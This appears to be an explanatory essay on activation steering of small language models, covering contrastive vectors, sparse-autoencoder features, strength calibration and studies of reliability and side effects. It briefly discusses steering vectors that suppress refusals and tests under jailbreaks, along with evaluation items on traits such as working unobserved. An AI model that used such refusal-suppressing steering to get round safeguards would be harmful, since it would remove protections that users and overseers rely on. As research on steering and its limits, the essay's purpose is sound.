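# Does fine-grained control over a small language model's features make its behaviour more predictable and reliable?

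## What is controlled, and what reliable control means

Activation steering methods change what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The prompt and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay the same. Researchers add a fixed list of numbers at a chosen point in the network every time the model runs to shift the output, for example towards flattery or away from refusals. Several groups published versions of this idea in 2023.

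Much of steering's appeal is its precision. It acts on one internal direction at a chosen strength, whereas a prompt or a round of retraining can affect much of what a model does. Some researchers argue that this gives better control. Experiments are needed to test that claim, and the answer also depends on definitions, because papers use "fine-grained" and "reliable" to mean several different things.

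### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this process in terms that much later work has adopted. Each layer takes a running vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds its output to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all previous layers. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

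In Llama 3.1 8B, a much-studied open model from Meta, the stream holds 4,096 numbers per token and runs through 32 layers, according to the configurations that Raj (2026) lists in *How Far Can You Steer?*

Since layers only add to the stream, a vector inserted at layer 13 stays in the sum and reaches every later layer, unless one of those layers writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the individual numbers in the stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with the weights that read from or write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. This is one reason researchers usually look for directions rather than individual numbers. An activation direction is a vector with as many numbers as the stream, and adding it moves each coordinate up or down by a particular amount. A feature is a property that the model represents internally. Researchers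 usually assume that each feature has its own direction, and that the stream lies further along that direction the more strongly the property is present.

### Steering with an average difference

The most common recipe for finding a direction is contrastive activation addition, or CAA. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their vectors from multiple-choice questions. One of these asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, with "yes" as option A and "no" as option B. The researchers ran the model twice on the same question, once with the letter A appended and once with B, and recorded the residual stream at the position of that letter. The two texts differ in a single token, so most of what they have in common cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other. Averaging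 over hundreds of such pairs gives the steering vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation at the chosen layer when question $i$ ends with the answer that shows the behaviour, $h_i^{-}$ is the activation when it ends with the opposite answer, and $N$ is the number of pairs. To steer, one adds the vector back at the same layer while the model writes:

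$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive value pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative value pushes it away. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. With a sycophancy vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B and a strength of 2, the model endorsed a user's plan to eat only dessert. At a strength of −2, it explained why the plan was bad.

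If the answer showing the behaviour were always labelled A, the average would mostly capture the difference between the letters A and B. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore randomised which letter went with which answer. They still found that a vector often worked better when the desired answer had one particular letter, and that the favoured letter differed between datasets.

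### Single features from a sparse autoencoder

CAA needs someone to decide on a behaviour in advance and to write examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works the other way round. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the first model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard form, an encoder followed by a decoder:

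$$z = \sigma(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list $z$ of feature activities. The function $\sigma$ sets an activity to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ by multiplying each active feature's vector by its activity and adding the results. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number of active features, and the second penalty makes $z$ sparse.

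The dictionary has many more features than the stream has dimensions. For Llama 3.1 8B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used a dictionary of about 65,000 features, roughly sixteen for every dimension of the stream. The features have no names until people, or another language model, label them based on the passages that activate them most, so a label such as "self-disclaimer" is a hypothesis about what the feature does.

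Each feature's decoder vector can serve as a steering vector. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen scaled it to length one and added a multiple of it to the stream. The alternative is clamping, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's large model Claude 3 Sonnet. They replaced the activity of one feature with a chosen value $c$, rebuilt the activation, and put back whatever part of the original the SAE had failed to reproduce. Because the decoder is linear, the whole procedure reduces to

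$$h' = h + (c - z_f)\,w_f$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's current activity and $w_f$ its decoder vector. Suppose $c$ is 10. On a token where the feature is silent the push is 10 units long (for a $w_f$ of length one), and on a token where its activity is already 4 the push is 6. Plain addition would push by the same amount in both places.

When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest recorded activity, the model described itself as the bridge. To change the model's behaviour, they usually had to push a feature beyond the range it reaches on ordinary text. They suspected this might be because related features normally activate together and they were changing only one. At around a hundred times the recorded maximum, the model typically repeated one token endlessly.

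### Prompting and fine-tuning

The two familiar ways of changing a model's behaviour are prompting, which adds text, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights. A system prompt contains instructions on how to respond. It takes up space in the context window and relies on the model's training to follow instructions. Fine-tuning continues training on examples, and its effect persists until someone restores the old weights. A steering vector instead changes the model's activations, and only while the code that adds it is running. Tan and colleagues consider it an advantage that steering leaves the weights unchanged, because further training can erase skills a model already had.

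Steering also takes little compute. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector for Llama 2 7B in under five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two GPUs. The methods can also be combined, as they applied their vectors on top of both system prompts and fine-tuning.

### Three meanings of "fine-grained"

A **precise intervention** changes a small, well-defined part of the model's internal state, such as one direction, one SAE feature, or something smaller. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) uses the phrase in this sense. Its method splits a block of activations into single dimensions and steers only some of them. It argues that different dimensions promote different words, so steering the whole block changes helpful and harmful dimensions together. But a smaller part is not necessarily a more meaningful one. If Elhage and colleagues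 are right that the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, then a single coordinate there is not a natural unit to change, even though it is small.

A **precise target** is an exactly specified behaviour. "Use upper case" is more exact than "sound like a caring friend", and a prompt can state either without intervening on any particular part of the network. A narrow intervention does not guarantee a narrow target either. *VIAS* (2026), which proposes a way to steer several values at once, notes that different values can produce similar steering vectors. Adding one such vector also moves the model along the other, even if the researcher chose the direction carefully.

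Exact targets can be harder to reach. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 targets, from emoji use to personas. An attempt succeeded if the answer was coherent and showed the target. For Gemma-2-2B with average-difference vectors, the success rate was 12% for surface features such as emojis or bold type, 30% for habits such as asking a clarifying question, and 27% for personas and topics. The other two models showed the same ordering. These rates pool every steering strength tried, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so they understate the success rate at a well-chosen strength.

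The third sense is **adjustable strength**, the hope that small changes in $\alpha$ produce small changes in behaviour. The original CAA results differ by behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, which is somewhat above the size range of interest, at strengths of −1, 0 and +1, and measured the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour. For corrigibility (accepting correction or change by humans), it rose from 0.45 to 0.57 to 0.83. For sycophancy, it was 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so steering in either direction lowered it.

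Even when a control pushes behaviour in the right direction, its effect may not grow evenly with strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports an S-shaped relation between steering strength and the probability that a concept appears, so one increase in strength can have almost no effect and the next a large one. Fan and colleagues found that some targets went from no visible effect to incoherent text within a small range of strengths, while others had a wide usable range.

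### Reliability, predictability and specificity

Reliability is how consistently an intervention produces the intended change across inputs. Tan and colleagues' standard is that a useful vector should shift behaviour in the desired direction on all inputs. An average can hide the inputs on which a vector fails to do this.

Suppose a score measures how strongly a model leans towards a flattering answer on each of ten questions. Steering raises the score by 2 on six questions and lowers it by 1 on the other four. The mean change is

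$$\frac{6 \times 2 - 4 \times 1}{10} = +0.8$$

which looks like a success, yet 40% of the inputs moved the wrong way. Papers call such inputs anti-steerable; "reversed" is plainer. A different vector that raised the score by exactly 0.8 on every question would have the same mean and no reversed inputs.

Increasing the strength does not fix the reversals. If effects are proportional to $\alpha$, doubling it raises the mean to +1.6, but the same four questions are still reversed, each now by 2. Suppose someone notices that these four are exactly the questions on which the flattering answer is option B. They could keep the original strength and subtract the vector on those questions instead of adding it. If subtracting the vector exactly reverses its effect, the mean is also +1.6, and no question is reversed.

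The choice of score matters too. Tan and colleagues used the logit of the target answer minus the logit of its opposite. With only two options, a difference of $m$ gives the target answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. A question that starts at −5 and gains 2 goes from a 0.7% chance of the flattering answer to about 5%, a change few users would notice. A question that starts at +0.5 and loses 1 drops from 62% to 38%, so the other answer becomes more likely. A modest reversal can therefore matter more in practice than a larger shift in the intended direction. The sample is also small. If the ten questions were a random sample, a 95% interval for the true share of reversed inputs would run from roughly 17% to 69%.

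Predictability is how well someone can forecast an intervention's effect on given inputs before trying it on them. The option-B pattern above is predictable in this sense, and so, to a lesser degree, is the letter preference that Tan and colleagues found in real vectors. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a steered answer would fall short, succeed or overshoot. It scored around 0.7 on new targets (1 is perfect), but it needs the first few tokens of the steered answer, so it can give a warning only after steering has begun. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) attempts the stricter task of forecasting from the unsteered model alone. It reports that how much another behaviour changes depends largely on that behaviour, while the direction of the change depends on how that behaviour interacts with the steered one.

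Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes only its target. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish it from efficacy, which is whether the target changes, and check it at three levels. For a vector meant to stop a model from refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, general specificity is whether the model still writes fluently and does well on unrelated tests. Control specificity is whether it still refuses harmful requests. Robust specificity is whether it still refuses them when the user wraps them in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's safeguards. An unintended change at any of these levels is a side effect.

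These qualities are independent of one another:

- A vector might raise flattery on every question, by amounts that nobody could have guessed, while also making the model worse at arithmetic. It is reliable in direction but neither predictable nor specific.
- The vector with the option-B pattern is predictable and unreliable. If it also lowers arithmetic scores by a known amount, it is unspecific as well, and no less predictable for that.
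- A vector might touch nothing except flattery and push it up or down as if by coin toss. That is specificity alone.

A method that predicts one property of steering may not predict another. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) screened SAE features before steering them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features it predicted to be clean had fewer side effects for a given steering effect, but they were not significantly more stable across contexts. In Pythia-70M, a far smaller model, the evidence was stronger for greater stability than for fewer side effects.

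### Comparing strengths and testing fairly

A strength of 100 can't be interpreted on its own, because its effect depends on the length of the steering vector and the length of the residual stream it is added to. The stream's length varies greatly. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured its average around the middle or later layers of three small models. The last column gives the length of the scaled steering vector divided by the length of the stream.

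| Model | Average length of the residual stream | A push of length 100, relative to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 2.9 |

The same push is a nudge in one model and overwhelms another. That ratio is the relative strength:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{r}$$

where $r$ is the typical length of the unsteered stream at that layer. Geometry gives some feel for it. A push at right angles to the stream turns it by about 27 degrees at a relative strength of 0.5, and by 45 degrees at 1.

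Papers use different lengths as the denominator. Raj uses the average for the layer, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the length at the token being pushed. The choice can change the ratio by a factor of nearly two, because in Qwen3-1.7B the average length is 1,577 over the prompt but about 840 over the model's own answer. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also divides by the length of the stream, on the grounds that it grows with model size. That pattern does not always hold across model families, since the largest model in the table has by far the smallest value.

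Researchers must also choose a layer and a strength, and this choice can make the intervention look more effective than it is. Raj compared nine strengths, including zero, at each of nine layers, and the best of these 81 settings will look good partly by luck. Researchers can correct for this by testing the intervention on held-out examples, which are of the same kind but were not used to build or tune it. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 examples to construct the vector, 300 to choose the settings and another 300 for the final test. Raj did not change the settings after choosing them, and did not restart the search when a result was poor.

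A held-out test still uses the same sort of question, in the same format, as the tuning data. Distribution shift is a change in the kind of input, prompt or answer format between tuning and use. Tan and colleagues built a vector without instructions about the behaviour, then applied it to prompts with instructions that encouraged or discouraged that behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues built vectors from multiple-choice letters and tested them on free-form answers. Anyone who deploys a vector will meet such shifts immediately, because users do not write in the format of the tuning data.

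### Why the evidence comes from small models

Developers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, or weights. "Small" here means up to about ten billion parameters. The recurring models are Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, several Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2.

These models are popular mainly because researchers can access their internals. Steering a model requires reading and overwriting its activations mid-computation, which outsiders can do freely only if the developer has published the weights. Several of these models also have ready-made SAEs, so researchers don't have to train their own. Sometimes the SAE was trained on a different version of the model from the one being steered. Two of the three SAEs that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used came from the base version of a model, before its training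 as an assistant, but were applied to the assistant version.

The other reason is that small models need less computing power. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen worked within the limits of a laptop, and halved the number of samples per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B to keep that run under ten hours. For most of their datasets, Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole experiment on Gemma 2 9B within a day on a single data-centre processor. Fan and colleagues produced 1.4 million steered answers to map where steering works, which would take far more computing power with a model a hundred times the size.

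Researchers also choose models partly out of habit. Tan and colleagues included Llama 2 7B Chat because earlier work had used it, and Raj tested it again in 2026, so a fair share of what is known about steering concerns one chat model from 2023.

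## The argument for precise control and the theory behind it

The argument for steering starts from the idea that a model stores each property it tracks, such as flattery or formality, along its own direction. If so, anyone who knows the direction can turn that property up or down without rewording a prompt until it works or collecting examples for retraining. *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, a 2024 post by Goodfire, a company that offered such controls, describes them as continuous and prompting as limited to discrete choices.

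Control takes more than the existence of directions, though. The full argument needs five premises, which support different conclusions.

| Premise | Claim | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Each behaviour corresponds to a direction in the activations | Everything below |
| Scaling | The further the state lies along the direction, the stronger the behaviour | Predictability when the strength changes |
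| Addition | Two pushes together have the sum of their separate effects | Predictability when someone combines vectors |
| Independence | A push along one direction leaves other features alone | Specificity |
| Uniformity | The same push has the same effect on every input | Reliability, and predictability on new inputs |

### What the premises require

Researchers usually call the features premise the linear representation hypothesis. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) pointed out that much work on steering assumes it implicitly. The scaling and addition premises follow a July 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. Hewitt (2026) quotes the note in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* and argues against both premises. In Olah's example of addition, feedback in an informal style is the sum of a vector for feedback and a vector for informality. In his example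 of scaling, an ambiguous reference to Monday puts the state less far along the Monday direction than a clear one does.

In symbols, the state at some layer is a sum of feature directions,

$$h = \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

and each behaviour depends only on its own amount $a_i$. Adding $\alpha d_1$ turns $a_1$ into $a_1 + \alpha$ and changes no other amount, so the other behaviours stay where they were. If the first behaviour has strength $g(a_1)$, the push changes it by $g(a_1 + \alpha) - g(a_1)$. That still depends on $a_1$, and therefore on the input, unless $g$ is a straight line. An answer that is already full of flattery may have little room for more. So uniformity is a stronger assumption than the linear representation hypothesis, and one can accept the hypothesis and still expect uneven effects.

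The features premise has considerable support. Adding vectors does steer models, and simple linear classifiers can recover many properties from the activations, as Hewitt grants. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as one behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering to four open models during a questionnaire about risk and during a risk-taking task. Largely separate directions changed what the models reported and what they did, so there may be no single "risk-taking direction" to find. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) suggests more generally that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the target behaviour.

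A steering vector can also work without matching the SAE feature for the same concept. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, built steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and looked for the matching SAE features among the top 20 components of each vector. The recovery rate was at most 0.4%, not significantly above chance. Gaps or wrong labels in the SAE's dictionary could produce the same result, so this is better evidence against pairing steering vectors with SAE features than against using directions at all. Researchers also disagree about which unit to use, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue for single neurons.

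The features can't be exactly independent, because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and the dictionary described earlier for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000 features. Some of them must overlap, a situation known as superposition. Two random directions in that space have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so a push of length 10 along one shifts the state by about 0.16 along the other. Over 65,000 features, the squares of these accidental shifts add up to about 16 times the square of the intended one. Later layers have thresholds, and it is plausible that most of the small shifts from random overlaps fall below them. Thresholds help less with related features such as flattery and politeness, whose directions may lie much closer together.

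### Whether small models are special

None of the five premises is about model size, and small and larger models seem to share much of the relevant structure. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took one model's internal state at the word "France", rotated and rescaled it, and used it to replace another model's state at "Germany" in the prompt "The capital of Germany is". The second model then answered "Paris". Across twelve models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, such transfers had a median accuracy of 41%, compared with 55% when the state came from the receiving model. The experiment tested factual recall rather than traits such as flattery, but it gives no reason to think that only small models have usable directions.

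If anything, the overlap calculation suggests that precise control is harder in small models. A model with a quarter of the dimensions has twice the typical cosine between random directions, though tracking fewer features could offset this. This is only weak evidence, because nobody knows how many features a model has.

### What a small push does

The argument does not need its premises to hold exactly. It would be enough if they held approximately and the size of the error were known, and calculus gives a way to check. Let $F(h)$ be the model's logits as a function of the state $h$ at the steered layer, with the rest of the prompt held fixed. Adding $\alpha d$ gives

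$$F(h + \alpha d) = F(h) + \alpha J(h)\,d + R.$$

Here $J(h)$ is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the state. The product $J(h)d$ has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and $R$ is what the linear approximation leaves out. For a small enough push, $R$ is negligible and the logits change by about $\alpha J(h)d$.

For small pushes, two of the premises now follow almost automatically. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the change, and pushing along $d_1 + d_2$ gives the sum of the two separate changes. This holds on any one input for any direction, even a random one, so a smooth response to small pushes is not evidence that someone has found a real feature.

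The same vector can affect inputs differently because $J$ depends on $h$. Suppose the score is again the logit of a flattering answer minus the logit of its opposite, and that on three questions the vector changes this score at rates of 3, 1 and −1 per unit of strength. At a strength of 0.5, the scores change by +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The average change is +0.5, but the score falls on the third question, which makes it a reversed input. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* uses the same expansion to explain that a feature's effect can be stable in some cases and erratic in others, depending on whether $J(h)d$ points the same way across contexts. The paper treats this as motivation rather than proof, and also uses it to suggest that a feature's direct effect on the logits might help predict how it steers.

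Specificity has a similar formula. If $\phi_j(h)$ is the activity of another feature later in the network, the push changes it by about $\alpha \nabla\phi_j(h) \cdot d$. This quantity is zero only if $d$ is at right angles to the direction in which the other feature is most sensitive, and that direction can also differ between inputs.

There are good reasons to expect $J(h)$ to vary. Transformers normalise the stream before each block of computation, which in the simplest version means rescaling it to a standard length. For a stream of $D$ numbers, the effect of a small push on the rescaled stream is

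$$\frac{\sqrt{D}}{\lVert h \rVert}\left(\alpha d - (\alpha d \cdot \hat{h})\,\hat{h}\right),$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the stream scaled to length one. The part of the push that lies along the stream disappears, and the rest shrinks in proportion to the stream's length, so an input with a stream twice as long responds half as much. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) includes normalisation as a separate factor in its formulas for this reason. The same formulas cover blocks with gated units, which multiply two numbers computed from the state. The effect of changing one of the two numbers depends on the current value of the other, and where the other is zero, a small change to the first does nothing.

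Some methods replace the fixed vector with a change that depends on the current activations. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* scales the activations up or down, on the grounds that a constant vector ignores the differences between inputs. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* gives a toy classification problem in which no fixed vector is sufficient. Its method adds a vector that depends linearly on the current activations. This did better than a fixed vector on complicated changes but needed more data on easy ones. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, likewise reports that training this dependence improved an edit to a 0.8-billion-parameter model.

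How well can one fixed vector do if someone chooses it with this problem in mind? Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, began with small weight changes that they had trained to produce a behaviour. For each input they calculated how the state at one layer starts to move as the weight change is gradually switched on, which gives a suitable push for that input. The pushes differ between inputs, and the fixed vector with the smallest squared error is their average. They also proved a bound:

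$$\text{mean squared error} \le \frac{L^2 Q^2}{2}$$

$L$ is the distance between the two most different states in the data, and $Q$ is the maximum rate at which the suitable push changes as the state varies. Doubling $L$ makes the bound on the error four times as loose, even if $Q$ stays the same. The theory then no longer rules out a large error, though the actual error may still be small.

Kunda and colleagues tested three writing styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) alone and in combination. Averaged over three small models, their vectors produced the requested style 46.4% of the time, compared with 27.4% for CAA vectors. The advantage varied widely between models. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B the rates were 64.7% for their vectors and 24.5% for CAA, but in Gemma-4-E2B they were only 32.0% and 26.2%. In Gemma, each method produced the analogy style in just 0.5% of answers.

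### When the push is large

The remainder $R$ grows with the square of the strength $\alpha$. For example, suppose the score on a question changes by $2\alpha - 2\alpha^2$, while the straight-line forecast is $2\alpha$. At a strength of 0.1, the forecast is 0.20 and the true change is 0.18, which is close enough for most purposes. At 0.5, the forecast is twice the true change. At 1, the forecast is a gain of 2 but the score doesn't change, and at 2, the forecast is a gain of 4 but the score falls by 4.

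*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* therefore recommends small pushes, but a small push may not produce a visible change. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) shows how easily a setting can overshoot. The force of a push depended on the stream's length, which rose from about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model to about 188 at layer 24. The same settings therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the steered text became incoherent. *Activation Flow* (2026) deals with curvature by taking small steps along a curve and recalculating the Jacobian at every point, instead of making one long push in a straight line.

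Even logits that respond in perfectly straight lines do not give an even dial. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses a simplified model in which uniformity holds exactly: steering adds $\alpha M(z)$ to the logit of word $z$ in every context, up to a constant shared by all words. $M(z)$ measures how much likelier the word is after texts that show the target concept than after texts that do not. Converting logits into probabilities gives

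$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

A word gains probability only while its $M$ is above the current average, and that average rises as the strength increases. Most words therefore gain probability at first and then lose it, and only those with the highest $M$ keep gaining.

Suppose three words are possible, "okay", "happy" and "ecstatic", with $M$ equal to 0, 1 and 2. If their starting probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%, the probability of "happy" peaks at a strength of 2.25. If they are 40%, 50% and 10%, it peaks at 0.69. The vector changes the logits in the same way in both contexts, but the best strength for the first overshoots in the second.

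The same analysis contains what may be the best theoretical argument for gentle steering. In its simplified model, when the strength is near zero, the harm to general prediction grows with the square of the strength, while the shift in the logits grows in proportion to it. Halving the strength therefore halves the shift but removes three quarters of the harm. In measurements on a million tokens of web text, the harm followed the expected U-shape around zero in every model tested, from a few million to several billion parameters. The paper also proves that at very high strengths, normalisation makes the steering vector outweigh everything else, so the logits converge to the same values for every prompt and the model stops responding to its input.

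### One direction, four tasks

The expansion also shows that a successful test leaves most of the push undetermined. Fixing the first-order change in two logits on each of 100 questions imposes at most 200 conditions on the push, following the count in *Activation Flow*. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, the push can still vary in at least 3,896 dimensions without changing any of those logits to first order. Pushes that differ in this way might have quite different effects on the next question, at another strength, or alongside a second vector.

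Hewitt's experiments, published in November 2026, exploit this kind of freedom. Hewitt used gradient descent to adjust a vector step by step until the steered model gave the desired answers, with a penalty to limit other changes in the output. In the first experiment, a single direction steered for four different tasks at four different strengths, and at each strength it steered for only one task, such as writing with negative sentiment. Moving from one of these strengths to the next therefore changed which behaviour appeared, contrary to the scaling premise that a higher strength gives more of the same behaviour.

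In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model well for its own task. Their sum steered the model for an unrelated third task, which contradicts the addition premise.

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural because an optimiser searched for them, and perhaps no vector made from average activations or taken from an SAE would behave this way. Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to call the other vectors more natural. An average of activations in a space of thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and several studies that Hewitt cites found that vectors produced by gradient descent steer better with less damage to quality. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but allows that such a definition may exist and that some directions may really be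 linear.

Two vectors can together favour a word that neither favours alone, even if their effects simply add. Suppose one vector adds 3 to the logit of a gloomy word, 2 to that of a rhyming word and −2 to that of a formal word, while a second adds −2, 2 and 3. If all three words start with equal logits, the gloomy word wins under the first vector and the formal word under the second. Under both together, the rhyming word wins because it gains 4 and the others gain 1 each. Each vector had a rhyme component that didn't affect which word won when the vector was tested alone. Hewitt attributes the results to strongly non-linear processing inside the model, which may well be right, but hidden components could produce something similar.

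The two explanations have much the same consequence for anyone using steering vectors. Testing two vectors separately does not establish what they do together, and testing a vector at one strength does not establish what it does at another. The experiments prove that vectors with these problems exist, but do not measure how common they are. An averaged CAA vector may behave more predictably than one built as a counterexample, but that has to be shown for each vector.

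### What steering changes inside a model

Hewitt worked from the model's outputs, while Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) looked at its internals in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* A push might change a quantity that the model then uses in its calculations, or it might merely bias those calculations towards the desired answer. The two can look alike on the inputs tested.

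Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a puzzle with known rules. The model receives a series of moves and writes down the state after each one. The state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers found a 16-dimensional subspace of the model's residual stream that carried this bit, and flipped the bit there without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the edited state on 80% of held-out items in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another. With 16-dimensional edits elsewhere in the stream, it did so about 2% of the time. When the researchers swapped the next move for a different one, the result changed as the rules required.

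This is close to the control described in the argument. But it depended on training. The same edit did no better than chance in the original model and in a version trained only to give final answers.

Shih and colleagues then steered the puzzle model with a function vector, which they built by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads that matter most for the task. It produced the target state on 64.3% of held-out examples, close to the 65.6% on the examples used to set its strength. Its effect on the output resembled that of a somewhat weaker version of the precise edit, but the change it made inside the model was more than twice as large. Only 5.7% to 13.4% of that change's squared length fell within the subspace that carried the bit. A random vector would have about 0.4% there (16 of 3,584 dimensions), so the function vector was related to the subspace but lay mostly outside it. Shih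 and colleagues leave open the possibility that later layers convert such a change into the right internal one.

Tests on ordinary word tasks, using models with no puzzle training, give further reason for doubt. Shih and colleagues started with prompts containing scrambled examples, then steered Qwen2.5-7B to put verbs into the past tense and Llama 3.1 8B to translate English into Spanish. They compared each steering vector with the change a correct prompt produces in the stream at the same layer.

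| | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector relative to the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |
| Effect at full length | 54% | 82% |
| Effect when shrunk to the natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The percentages are shares of the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at every remaining layer. The vectors worked only when they were far larger than anything the correct prompt produced there, whereas the expansion holds only for small pushes. Direction mattered in Llama, where other vectors of equal length had little effect or the opposite effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task had an effect of 67%, at least as large as that of the right vector. These two settings were selected because steering worked in them, so the results are weak evidence about Qwen and Llama models in general.

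In another test, the researchers assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then switched the assignment without changing the underlying task. If a vector represented "choose the correct answer", its effect should switch labels too. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned mapping on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. The effect of steering did not follow the mapping. The part that depended on which label was correct slightly favoured the wrong answer in both models, and another part stayed tied to the same label regardless of what it stood for.

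The difference matters most for untested cases. After the precise edit in the puzzle, anyone who knows the rules can work out what the model should do next, even after a move that was never tested. With a function vector, we have only a success rate to go on. The close match between 65.6% and 64.3% suggests that this rate carries over to more questions of the same kind. It doesn't show that the rate will hold when the labels or the format change, even if the unsteered model handles the change easily.

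## Experiments that measure the effect on each input

In theory, then, adding the same vector can affect some inputs differently from others. Researchers can measure these differences directly by asking a model hundreds of questions about one behaviour, with and without the vector, and recording the change on each question. Tan and colleagues were the first to do this across many behaviours, and most later work on reliability starts from their results.

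### Forty behaviours, question by question

The study covered 40 datasets. Most came from a collection of questions that a language model wrote to test the personality, opinions and ambitions of other models. The collection has 1,000 questions per behaviour. Every question has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For example, one question is whether the model would say that it can reach its goals better by working unobserved.

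Tan and colleagues built a CAA vector from 40% of each dataset, chose their settings on 10% and tested on the other half. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, which is somewhat too large to count as small. On each test question they measured the logit difference between the two answers at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line. They call the slope of that line steerability. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, it is

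$$s = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, m(\alpha_k)}{\sum_k \alpha_k^2}$$

where $m(\alpha_k)$ is the logit difference at strength $\alpha_k$. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength adds about 2 to the logit difference. A negative slope marks a reversed input.

Every behaviour had some reversed inputs, and in several datasets nearly half were reversed. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also push about half of the inputs the wrong way, but mostly by small amounts, so the slopes would cluster around zero. In some of the datasets that steered worst, such as one about preferring small immediate rewards, the slopes instead formed two separate clusters. When one of those clusters is clearly negative, the vector does have an effect, and the sign of that effect depends on something about the input. Datasets that steered well, such as one about accepting a neutral change of goals, tended to have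 a single cluster, though still a wide one.

A badly chosen layer probably doesn't explain the worst results. Tan and colleagues steered at one fixed layer per model, then repeated the layer search on the datasets where steering did worst. The same layer was still the best for almost all of them.

### Why balanced data did not remove the letter bias

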